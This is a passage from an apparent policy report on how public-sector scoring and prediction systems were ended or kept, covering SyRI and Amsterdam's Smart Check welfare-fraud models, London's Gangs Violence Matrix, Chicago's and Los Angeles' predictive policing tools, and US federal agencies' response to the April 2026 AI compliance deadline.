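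The software compared the combined files with a secret set of risk indicators and marked the people with the highest scores as worth investigating. The ministry then sent their data and scores to the responsible agency, which could check its files, visit the person's home or call a hearing to prepare a penalty, according to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020). Four local authorities had used the system by early 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). Its projects had not led to any new fraud cases, according to Dutch press reports in 2019.

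A coalition of civil rights groups and others sued the state. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it, but they found that the law did not strike the required fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives.

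Secrecy was central to the court's reasoning. The state had refused to disclose the indicators or the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. As a result, neither the court nor those affected could check how the system worked, or whether it singled out people for being poor or having an immigrant background. The state did not have to tell residents that it had processed their data, the categories of data were very wide, and nobody independent reviewed projects in advance. The court held that the law offered too little protection against possible discrimination, which is easier to prove about a secret system than actual discrimination. It did not find that SyRI had in fact discriminated.

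The ruling deprived the SyRI provisions of legal effect, and the government did not appeal. Few authorities used the system, so the government lost little by giving it up, and with so few completed cases it had little to reverse.

In 2022 journalists reported that officials were still using a reduced version of SyRI to select households in some poor neighbourhoods. A broader law on data sharing, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), passed the Senate in June 2024 and came into force in 2025. It allows four named partnerships to pool and analyse personal data from public bodies and, in some cases, private ones. Opponents call it "Super SyRI", which is a fair description of the data pooling. But the partnerships deal mainly with organised crime, money laundering, unexplained wealth and people with complex problems, so the law does not restore neighbourhood-wide scoring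 for benefit fraud.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications, while the childcare-benefit affair was still in the news. Caseworkers normally read each application and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, call the applicant in or visit their home. Smart Check was meant to take over the initial screening. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, examined the model for eight months and published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city shared its code, but European data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned only aggregate figures.

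The City of Amsterdam set its goals in advance: to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and have the model outperform its caseworkers. It published no figure for how far the model could fall short before the city had to stop using it, but it promised in the national register of algorithms to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

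The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them gender, nationality or ethnic background, and sent anyone with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Its developers trained it on past investigations. Staff had considered more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in their normal work. The city admitted that the label "worth investigating" was partly a matter of opinion.

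The city had to define equal treatment before it could test for bias. The figures for the first version of the model show how much the result depended on that definition.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Without Dutch nationality | With Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33% | 40% |
| Wrong flags as a share of everyone who should not have been flagged | 44% | 26% |

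Foreign applicants fared worse in every row except the third, where a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. In this data, investigators had considered 60 per cent of the foreign applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When those rates differ, no adjustment can in practice equalise all the measures. The city chose to equalise the second row because the harm comes from being investigated for no reason. That choice was defensible. An agency that writes an exit criterion about bias also has to choose a measure in advance, or managers can later pick the one that suits them.

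The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag foreign nationals than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased than the caseworkers.

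The developers corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to non-Western applicants who had done nothing wrong and to Western applicants who deserved investigation, and less to the opposite cases. Afterwards the two groups had nearly the same share of wrong flags. As a side effect, the correction made wrong flags even more likely for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to get one.

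From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the other direction: Dutch applicants were now more likely than foreign ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. Investigations went up instead of down, and investigators were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem.

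Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it, because three months of applications yield few wrong flags in each group. The city also couldn't compare the model directly with its caseworkers, because the model had replaced them for the whole trial. Leaving a random share of applications to caseworkers would have allowed that comparison.

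Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project, and the city announced the decision in late November 2023. The model had missed its main goals, and another round of corrections might have shifted the bias again. The city said it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, but called this an estimate because its own staff had done most of the work.

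### What made the exits different

| | Evidence available | Dependence on the system | Who could say stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority's model | Complaints and warnings from 2013, but no proper look at whom it selected until late 2019 | Part of the monthly payment routine | Toeslagen's managers, who had built it |
| SyRI | Almost none in public, because the indicators were secret | Low, with four local authorities using it | The ministry, and in the end a court |
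| Smart Check | Wrong flags by group, before and during the trial | Low, as caseworkers could resume the screening at once | An elected alderman who had promised a decision |

The tax authority seems to have depended on its model less than its long use of it suggests. When Toeslagen needed the staff elsewhere, it stopped the checks and continued to pay benefits. It had no comparable reason to stop earlier, because nobody with power over the model had seen figures on which people were selected. The data protection authority had the power to investigate, but it started from a false answer in 2017 and took three years to publish its findings.

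Amsterdam had such figures and acted within three months of the trial. But it also had the easiest decision, because no official's career yet depended on Smart Check, the budget did not rely on it, and the city had few past decisions to reopen. An agency with the same test results after six years of daily use might well have ordered another correction.

### The case for scoring

An agency that can't check every claim has to choose which ones to check. If it chooses at random, most checks will fall on people who have done nothing wrong, and it will miss errors it could have predicted. Besides catching fraudsters, the tax authority wanted to find mistakes before they grew into large debts. A check in the second month of a claim can spare a family from having to repay two years of benefits. The harm came largely from what officials did after a check and from the legal consequences.

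Software is also easier to test than human judgement. Amsterdam could run the same applications through two versions of its model and count the wrong flags, which it could hardly do with caseworkers. Nobody had measured bias in the caseworkers' past selections until the city needed a standard for judging the software. Those selections were biased too, with women more likely than men to be investigated for no reason, and Dutch nationals somewhat more likely than foreign ones. When the city ended the pilot, caseworkers took over the screening again.

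## Police lists and crime forecasts in London, Chicago and Los Angeles

A welfare applicant selected by Amsterdam's model faced one investigation and then got a decision. Police forces have used similar scoring to list people to watch, and someone can stay on such a list for years without knowing it. Other police software scores places to forecast where burglaries or car thefts are likely. Four of these tools were retired between 2019 and 2024.

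| Tool | Who or what police ranked | In use | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs Violence Matrix, London | Suspected gang members | 2012–2024 | A different scoring tool, still in use in July 2026 |
| Strategic Subject List, Chicago | Anyone arrested in the past four years | 2012–2019 | The police had no successor ready |
| LASER, Los Angeles | People and places | 2011–2019 | A new patrol strategy |
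| PredPol, Los Angeles | Places | 2011–2020 | The vendor changed its name, and another company later took over its staff and patents |

### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

The Metropolitan Police, or Met, set up the Matrix after the London riots of August 2011. Each of the 32 boroughs kept its own list, and the force combined them. According to the Met, officers could add anyone identified as a gang member if reliable intelligence from more than one source supported the identification. They then scored the person on evidence of violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence about access to weapons or involvement in gang violence. The total score put each person in a red, amber or green band.

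The bands covered both the harm a person might do and the risk that someone would harm them, so being stabbed could raise a person's score. Ffrench and Whitfield (2024), in *Escaping the Matrix*, call the Matrix "nothing more than a spreadsheet of names". Katrina Ffrench founded UNJUST UK, which sued the Met over the Matrix, but the description fits the technology, which was a list and a points system.

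The Met shared the list with councils, housing providers, schools, the benefits and immigration departments and the agency that issues driving licences. In *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018), Amnesty International described a young man who lost his college place after the college learned that police had listed him. A family received a letter threatening eviction unless their son, who had been dead for more than a year, left his gang.

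### The investigations of 2018

Amnesty counted 3,806 people on the list in October 2017. It found that 78 per cent were Black, compared with 27 per cent of the people whom police had identified as responsible for serious youth violence. It also found that the criteria were vague enough for officers to list people because of their friends or the music videos they shared.

In November the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, ordered the Met to change how it ran the Matrix, though it accepted that the police had a valid reason to keep such a database. SCL's *Met Police's use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018), drawing on the order, reports that officers had sent unencrypted and unredacted copies of the full list to public and private bodies. Some officers presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than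 one gang crime had gang links. Some boroughs continued to monitor people they had removed from the Matrix by keeping them on an informal list of "gang associates" on an officer's own drive. The Met asked the ICO to issue a preliminary notice instead of the order and allow six months to respond, but the ICO refused.

Sharing a police list is hard to undo, as a leak in 2017 showed. An employee of Newham council in east London emailed an unredacted copy with 203 names to 44 people, and gang members later obtained photographs of it through Snapchat. The ICO fined the council £145,000 in 2019, though it could not establish whether the leak had contributed to violence in the borough.

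The mayor's office published its own review in December 2018, covering more than 7,000 people who had been on the list. According to the Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018), people stayed on the list for more than two years on average, and at any time 38 per cent had a harm score of zero. The review called the Matrix a useful tool for reducing violence and made nine recommendations, most of them about training, record-keeping and openness.

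The police based their defence largely on this review. Convictions, cautions and warnings rose before people joined the list, fell sharply while they were on it and continued to fall more slowly after they left. The Metropolitan Police inferred that the Matrix "saves lives", but that inference is too strong, because police tend to list people when their offending is at its peak, and it usually falls from there anyway. Around a third of the people listed were also in custody. Awate Suleiman, a musician who sued the Met together with UNJUST UK, says the mayor's researchers claimed to have accounted for ageing but could not explain why being listed would help people.

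The police had better evidence that the list included many people close to serious violence. BBC News' *Met Police's gangs database shared victims' data* reported that a fifth of London's murder victims in the first nine months of 2018 were already on it, as were almost half of the suspects charged over 100 killings. *The Matrix Reloaded* (Arditti and Bryant, 2018) argued for improving the list instead of dismantling it, and these figures support that argument, though they don't show that being listed protected anyone. Arditti worked for the Met.

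### Four years of repair

The Met rewrote its rules, trained its officers and began monthly audits of who had opened the list. It also stopped sending partners whole lists until they signed data-sharing agreements, which 12 of the 32 boroughs had done by early 2021. In 2019 officers re-examined everyone in the green band and removed 488 people, according to the *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Met. The ICO said it was satisfied in February 2020 and lifted its order.

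These fixes made the list much smaller but hardly changed its make-up, as figures in MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) show.

| | October 2017 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People listed | 3,783 | 2,012 |
| Black | 78% | 80% |
| In the green band | 64% | 65% |
| Under 18 | 14% | 8% |

In MOPAC's modelling, a person's offending history was the strongest predictor of being listed, but ethnicity still had some effect. The share of new additions who were Black fell from 83 per cent in 2019 to 73 per cent in 2021, so the list might eventually have become less unequal. Nobody had said how far or how fast the list had to improve for the Met to keep it.

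### The settlement and the end

Suleiman had spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix. It was only after he began legal proceedings that the Met told him he wasn't. He and UNJUST UK brought their claim in January 2021 with the human rights organisation Liberty, and the Met settled it in November 2022, days before the hearing.

The Met conceded that the Matrix had breached the right to private life, but did not admit racial discrimination. In the concession, quoted by Ffrench and Whitfield, the force accepted that it had lacked "clear, published, legally enforceable policies" for the Matrix until 31 October 2022, and could not show that its interference with people's privacy was proportionate. The ICO had lifted its order more than two and a half years earlier, so the Met had satisfied its data regulator while still running the list unlawfully.

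The force also removed more than 1,100 people from the green band, 65 per cent of everyone then listed. Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) credits the lawsuit, while the Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022) credits MOPAC's latest review. The review came out on 31 October, about two weeks before the hearing, and the lawsuit and the review probably both mattered. The Met still called the Matrix effective and promised to redesign it, but closed it fifteen months later, on 13 February 2024.

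The Met first planned to delete the data within three months. UNJUST UK and Liberty objected because people who had never known they were listed would lose the evidence they needed for a claim. The force agreed to wait until 13 February 2025, and in the meantime kept the data solely to answer people who asked about their own records. Its page on the Matrix describes the deletion only as a plan.

Under the settlement, the Met had to tell its partners which people it had removed. Telling them could not restore a college place or a tenancy, and Ffrench and Whitfield say that some agencies had created their own gang databases. In *Gangs*, her answer to a parliamentary question as a Home Office minister, Johnson (2025) left the deletion to the police and pointed to the ICO's powers over shared data. She cited the 2018 order as if it were still in force, although the ICO had lifted it five years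 earlier.

The Met now uses the Violence Harm Assessment, which BBC News' *Met Police scraps controversial gang database* describes as an existing tool that the force adapted. It scores people on violent offences instead of gang membership, and the police do not share it with partners. Entries seem to expire much faster than they did on the Matrix. The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) count 1,632 people on 3 July 2026, including 371 in prison. In the previous four months, 770 people were added and 710 came off, about 45 per cent of those on it in March. The assessment is a real replacement for the Matrix, but it has not removed the racial imbalance. In May 2024, 67 per cent of the people on it were Black.

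### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built Chicago's model, with federal grants to the police of $3.8 million. It estimated a person's risk of shooting someone or being shot, without distinguishing between the two. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs of the last two of its six versions:

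- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- the number of times the person had been shot, or been the victim of a serious assault
- arrests for violence and for illegal weapons
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling
- drug arrests and gang affiliation, in version 5 only.

The researchers scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for speeding, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. A gunshot victim with no arrests had no score, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested.

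The police used the scores to choose people for home visits that combined a warning with an offer of social services. District commanders could also use them to pick repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. Officers received little guidance on whether to treat a high score as a reason to help someone or to punish them.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the first version. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the 426 people whom the 2013 pilot ranked as most at risk with people who had similar records and social ties but were not on the list. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. The city's murder rate did not fall measurably below its earlier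 trend.

The list also missed almost everyone it was meant to protect, since only three of the city's 405 murder victims in the year after its launch were on it. The study was not randomised, so unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of the result. It also tested the combined effect of the list and the officers' response to it, and officers often did very little. A better model might have helped if the police had known how to respond to a high score.

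The police replied that RAND had tested an obsolete model, and by the time the report came out they were using version 5. They told the *New York Times* in 2016 that more than 70 per cent of the people shot in Chicago that year were on the list. If they were counting everyone with a score, the figure is weak evidence, because the list by then covered hundreds of thousands of people with recent arrests. Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5. A department that changes its model every year or so can dismiss each evaluation as out of date, unless it has to test each new version before using it.

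The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the police had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Any officer could look them up. One district commander thought about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, when the police's own data showed 16 per cent. Senior staff said no outside agency had the scores, but the police had shared them with the county sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office. The model also counted arrests that had never led to a conviction, so an arrest could raise someone's score even if a court cleared them.

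The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after the grant expired. That January they still had no plan for running the model without federal money, and in August they had no copy of it, because the university did the calculations. The end of the grant worked much like a sunset clause. The programme could continue only if somebody found new money and staff for a model with a poor evaluation and many critics, and nobody did. But a useful model would have faced the same deadline, and the inspector general criticised the police for not planning how to keep the model running.

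Risk scores can stay in police records after the model that produced them is retired. From March 2015, Chicago officers had written the scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The inspector general told the police to remove scores from their databases, cut off outside access and delete references to the model from standing orders. Police continued the home visits but chose people in other ways.

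### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in one division in 2011, also with federal money. Analysts marked zones with a history of gun crime for extra patrols and drew up bulletins of "chronic offenders" for officers to watch for. They gave a person five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, an arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on record, plus one point for each recent police contact.

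Because each stop adds a point, being named in the bulletin could itself raise a person's score. A man on parole whom police believe to be in a gang starts with 10 points. If the bulletin prompts officers to stop him five times, he has 15 points even if he has done nothing new.

PredPol, a commercial product that grew out of research with the LAPD, forecast only the locations of crimes. It used the type, time and location of past crimes to mark boxes 500 feet square where burglary or vehicle crime was most likely on the next shift. In its model, which came from the study of earthquakes, a burglary temporarily raises the estimated risk nearby, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

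The evidence for PredPol is better than for most police software. Mohler and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, randomly assigned days in three LAPD divisions to patrol maps from either the software or a crime analyst. Patrols that followed the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while those that followed the analyst had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, so independent confirmation would be valuable. In 2023, however, the newsroom The Markup compared 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched. Patrols may have deterred some of the predicted crimes, but that is unlikely to explain so low a rate.

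Uchida and Swatt (2013) found that violent crime fell in the first division to use LASER after the programme began, with murders down by about 23 per cent a month. Uchida's firm had helped the LAPD design the programme, and the study covered one division while police were trying several things at once.

The LAPD's inspector general, who reports to a civilian commission, reviewed both programmes in March 2019. He found that divisions had chosen chronic offenders inconsistently. Of those listed, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. Records of officers' time in the marked places were too unreliable to show whether either programme reduced crime.

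The LAPD had already suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018, under pressure from campaigners, and it ended the rest of LASER in April 2019. The police chief, Michel Moore, dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing its cost during the pandemic. Campaigners who had fought the software for years claimed a victory, but the LAPD never conceded that the forecasts were biased or inaccurate.

### How police records can appear to confirm a forecast

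Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a month. The police have ten patrols and, for historical reasons, send six to North and four to South. Each patrol discovers two offences a month, so the records show 12 offences in North and eight in South. Software that uses only these records will rank North as more dangerous.

What happens next depends on how police use the ranking and where the records come from.

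| Rule for next month's patrols | Source of records | Patrols next month, North and South | Recorded offences next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded crime | Patrols only | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| Eight to the top-ranked district | Patrols only | 8 and 2 | 16 and 4 |
| In proportion to recorded crime | Patrols, plus 30 victims' reports in each district | 5.25 and 4.75 | 40.5 and 39.5 |

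In the first row, the original imbalance persists, and every month's records seem to support it. In the second, it grows, and North appears to have four times as much crime as South. In the third, reports from victims shift the patrols back towards an equal split within a few months.

The third result assumes that victims in both districts are equally willing to call the police. If victims report 30 offences in North and only 20 in South, the patrols settle at six and four, even if they start out equal.

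Researchers have found the same patterns in more realistic models. Ensign and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) that software learning only from what patrols discover can keep sending police to the same district regardless of the true crime rates. Adding victims' reports to the data reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers also showed that giving less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled places can correct it. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) ran simulations based on survey data from Bogotá and found that unequal reporting by victims can skew forecasts even when the software uses no police discoveries.

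In the best-known demonstration, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug records from Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police mainly to the poorer, largely non-white areas where they had already made most of their drug arrests. Oakland did not use PredPol, and the company pointed out that it did not forecast drug crime. That is a good defence of forecasts for burglary and car theft, which victims often report for insurance, but it would not apply to the LASER and Chicago lists, which counted police contacts and arrests.

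There is little evidence from live use. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests in the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in racial make-up between days when officers used PredPol's maps and days when they used an analyst's. PredPol did not appear to make arrests more unequal than existing practice. But the analysts worked from the same crime records, so the comparison can't show whether both sets of maps sent officers to the wrong places.

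### PredPol after Los Angeles

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021 and presented its product as a way to manage patrols. In 2023 *Wired* reported that SoundThinking, until recently called ShotSpotter, was hiring Geolitica's engineers and acquiring its patents and customers. Geolitica was to close at the end of that year, and its customers were to move to SoundThinking's ResourceRouter, which also uses crime forecasts to direct patrols. ResourceRouter grew out of HunchLab, a PredPol competitor that SoundThinking bought in 2018. A police force could therefore move from PredPol to Geolitica to ResourceRouter without ever reconsidering whether it wanted to use crime forecasts.

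In 2020 the LAPD adopted a strategy called data-informed community-focused policing, which still uses crime data to choose where to focus but also asks officers to work with residents. The *Guardian* reported in 2021 that the strategy shared many of the older programmes' flaws. It can reproduce the imbalance between North and South, because that can happen whenever commanders rely on a map of recorded crime.

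Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in June 2020. The ordinance covers any software that uses data to forecast crime. The city council can allow an exception only after finding that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the technology protects people's civil rights.

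## The US federal order to comply or discontinue by April 2026

On 3 April 2025 the White House gave every US federal agency 365 days to put a set of minimum practices in place for any AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The order covered many kinds of software, including tools already in use. Agencies documented safeguards for many tools, some of them months late, but reported very few retirements.

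### The third order since 2020

A 2020 executive order had already directed agencies to list their uses of AI and to bring each into line with the order's principles or retire it. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that several departments, including Homeland Security, Commerce, and Health and Human Services, still needed a plan for doing so.

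The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the second order in March 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affected rights or safety. After that date, they had to stop using any tool that did not follow those practices. In a footnote, OMB left each agency to work out how to decommission existing tools safely without disrupting essential work.

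The next administration replaced that memo four months after its deadline, before the longest extensions could have run out. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) kept most of the practices but set a new deadline of April 2026.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for tools in use | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extensions | One, of up to a year | None |
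| Who can decide that a listed use is not covered | The agency's chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment of that system | An appropriate official, who must notify the chief AI officer in writing |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration |
| Waivers | From the chief AI officer, who must recertify them every year | The same |
| Human review of tools in use | At least once a year, with new testing | Periodic, on a schedule the agency sets |

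Both memos allow a waiver if meeting a requirement would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the newer memo's standard as more permissive. The rules that became looser were those on pilots and on deciding that a use is not covered, and agencies relied on both in 2026.

### What the order required

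M-25-21 requires seven practices for high-impact AI. An agency must

- test the tool before deploying it
- write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights, with comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency and the signature of the official who accepts the risk
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
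- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

None of these seven is an exit criterion, because none sets a result at which a tool must be retired. A face-matching app that is wrong one time in ten could meet all seven if an official signs off on the risk. Vought ordered agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate, but each agency decides for itself whether it can mitigate them. M-24-10 was somewhat stricter because it also directed agencies not to use a tool whose expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

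The order was also closer to a pause than to retirement, because an agency that missed the deadline had to "safely discontinue" the tool but could bring it back after completing the missing steps. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using the tool anyway. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person flagged by a non-compliant tool would need some other law to challenge it.

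The sunset clause in M-25-21 applies to the Chief AI Officer Council, which coordinates agencies' use of AI. The council ends in April 2030, five years after the memo's date, unless OMB's director authorises it to continue. The memo sets no expiry date for any AI use. The nearest equivalent is a review clause, which requires every impact assessment to include a schedule for reassessing the tool. An agency that skipped a reassessment would arguably no longer comply and would have to stop using the tool, but it would have to reach that conclusion itself.

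### How a tool could stay in use without the safeguards

The seven practices apply only if a tool's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including police risk assessments of individuals, crime forecasts, facial recognition and the detection of benefit fraud. A federal version of Chicago's list or Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore be covered at first, but an official could remove it by documenting why its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

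Human review alone should not be enough to justify this, because Vought wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But under the memo, AI can also be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome. A tool that finds a document for a caseworker is an easy example. Ana's case is harder because the officer who approved the notice had only a few minutes and little to go on except the software's figure.

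An agency can also call the tool a pilot. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot and the agency must let people opt out where possible, but the memo sets no limit on how long a pilot can last or how many people it can affect. The third route, a waiver, leaves the clearest record because the chief AI officer must justify it for the specific system, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

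Some software needs none of these routes because it doesn't count as AI under the definition, which excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. A federal Robodebt would therefore have fallen outside the order. In Ana's agency, the order would cover the vendor's scoring model but not the nightly rule that invented her debt. The gap is odder because the memo says no system is too simple to qualify. A two-variable regression counts as AI if the software learned the weights from data, but a formula written by an official does not, even if it is far more harmful.

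The order also does not cover city and state systems, even when federal money pays for them. M-24-10 stated that agencies did not have to make the practices a condition of federal grants. Such grants had funded both Chicago's list and LASER.

### What agencies reported in April 2026

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the fullest account of the deadline. The reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their inventories, the public lists of AI uses that agencies must update at least once a year.

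| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Recorded safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and kept two uses with no information about appeals |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with its independent review and monitoring plan unfinished |
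| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| General Services Administration | Had terminated nothing, and did not list uses by risk level |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Published no update and did not answer FedScoop |

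Veterans Affairs has the best claim to have done what the order required. Its 90 uses include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and ending such tools abruptly could harm patients. Adding the missing safeguards to a useful medical tool is better than retiring it. The inventory shows that staff filled in the required fields, but not how good the tests or assessments were.

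NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency each kept a tool that, according to their own inventories, did not meet the requirements. Read literally, the memo required both agencies to stop using those tools on 3 April. The State Department's spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory showed the pilot as retired. The Labor Department did not say how many uses it had paused or discontinued.

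The agencies may have relabelled these uses because the original labels were overcautious, rather than to evade the requirements. The Department of Energy's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot assistants at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency's was a records management system. Neither seems likely to have been a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The Department of Energy also had one of the few waivers in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that had skipped its independent review. The tool did not need the waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

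Other agencies, including the Small Business Administration (SBA), reported no high-impact uses. A month later, GAO found that the SBA had not reported its AI uses consistently (Collins, 2026, *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*).

The Justice Department was the furthest from complying. According to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*, before the deadline the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, and the department's other divisions with such uses were in a similar position. The article also reported that the department had withheld some information from the inventory.

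### Homeland Security's relabelled tools

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) matters most here because it includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Under the earlier memo, DHS (2024) listed 158 active uses of AI. By January 2026 it had 205. Of these, 51 were high-impact, 108 were not, and 46 were presumed high-impact until DHS decided otherwise (FedScoop, *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, 2026). Many of the 46 were at ICE and CBP.

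One of the 46 is ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE officers find people to arrest. DHS argues that the tool's output is only address data and not a principal basis for any decision. It also says officers review the data by hand, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. DHS says the tower's software only reports that something is there.

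Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, rejects this reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. She points out that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the tower's alerts determine where they go. A person who has seen an output also cannot judge the case as if they had not. DHS did put several of its immigration enforcement tools in the high-impact category, so she goes too far in suggesting that it kept them all out. But her argument about the tower is persuasive, because the memo requires only "a" principal basis, not the sole one, and without the alert, agents would often have no reason to go. DHS could support its position by publishing how often officers reject an alert or an address after checking it.

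DHS accepted the high-impact label for Mobile Fortify, ICE's most controversial tool. Officers use the app in the street to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. ICE began using it in May 2025, a month after Vought's memo, which requires an impact assessment before deployment. Eight months later, ICE had not finished the assessment and had no fail-safe or appeal process for the app.

DHS published nothing new by 3 April. A partial government shutdown had limited its work for about seven weeks by then, which is a reasonable excuse for the late update but a weak one for continuing to use the tools. The update, dated 12 June, appeared in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards and changed the status of several tools.

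- CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed earlier.
- DHS reclassified a database of visa applicants on the ground that it works as an advanced search function.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status without explanation and deleted its entries on safeguards.
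- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact, but said an appeal process was not applicable.

The pilot exemption can make it hard to tell whether an agency has reduced its use of a tool. ICE may have cut its use of the licence-plate tool to a small trial or only relabelled it as a pilot, and the inventory is consistent with both.

DHS also retired four uses between January and the July publication. They were a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water, a CBP coding assistant that had never been deployed, ICE's Hurricane Score, and an ICE program for screening job applicants' résumés that the agency had introduced only in January.

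The Hurricane Score is the clearest case of an enforcement system ending around the April 2026 deadline. ICE began using it in February 2019 to estimate, on a scale of one to five, how likely people living in the community during their immigration cases were to abscond. ICE kept using it after the December 2024 deadline and retired it after more than seven years. FedScoop reported no official reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended, in which case ICE might have dropped it without an order from OMB.

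### A power to waive any requirement

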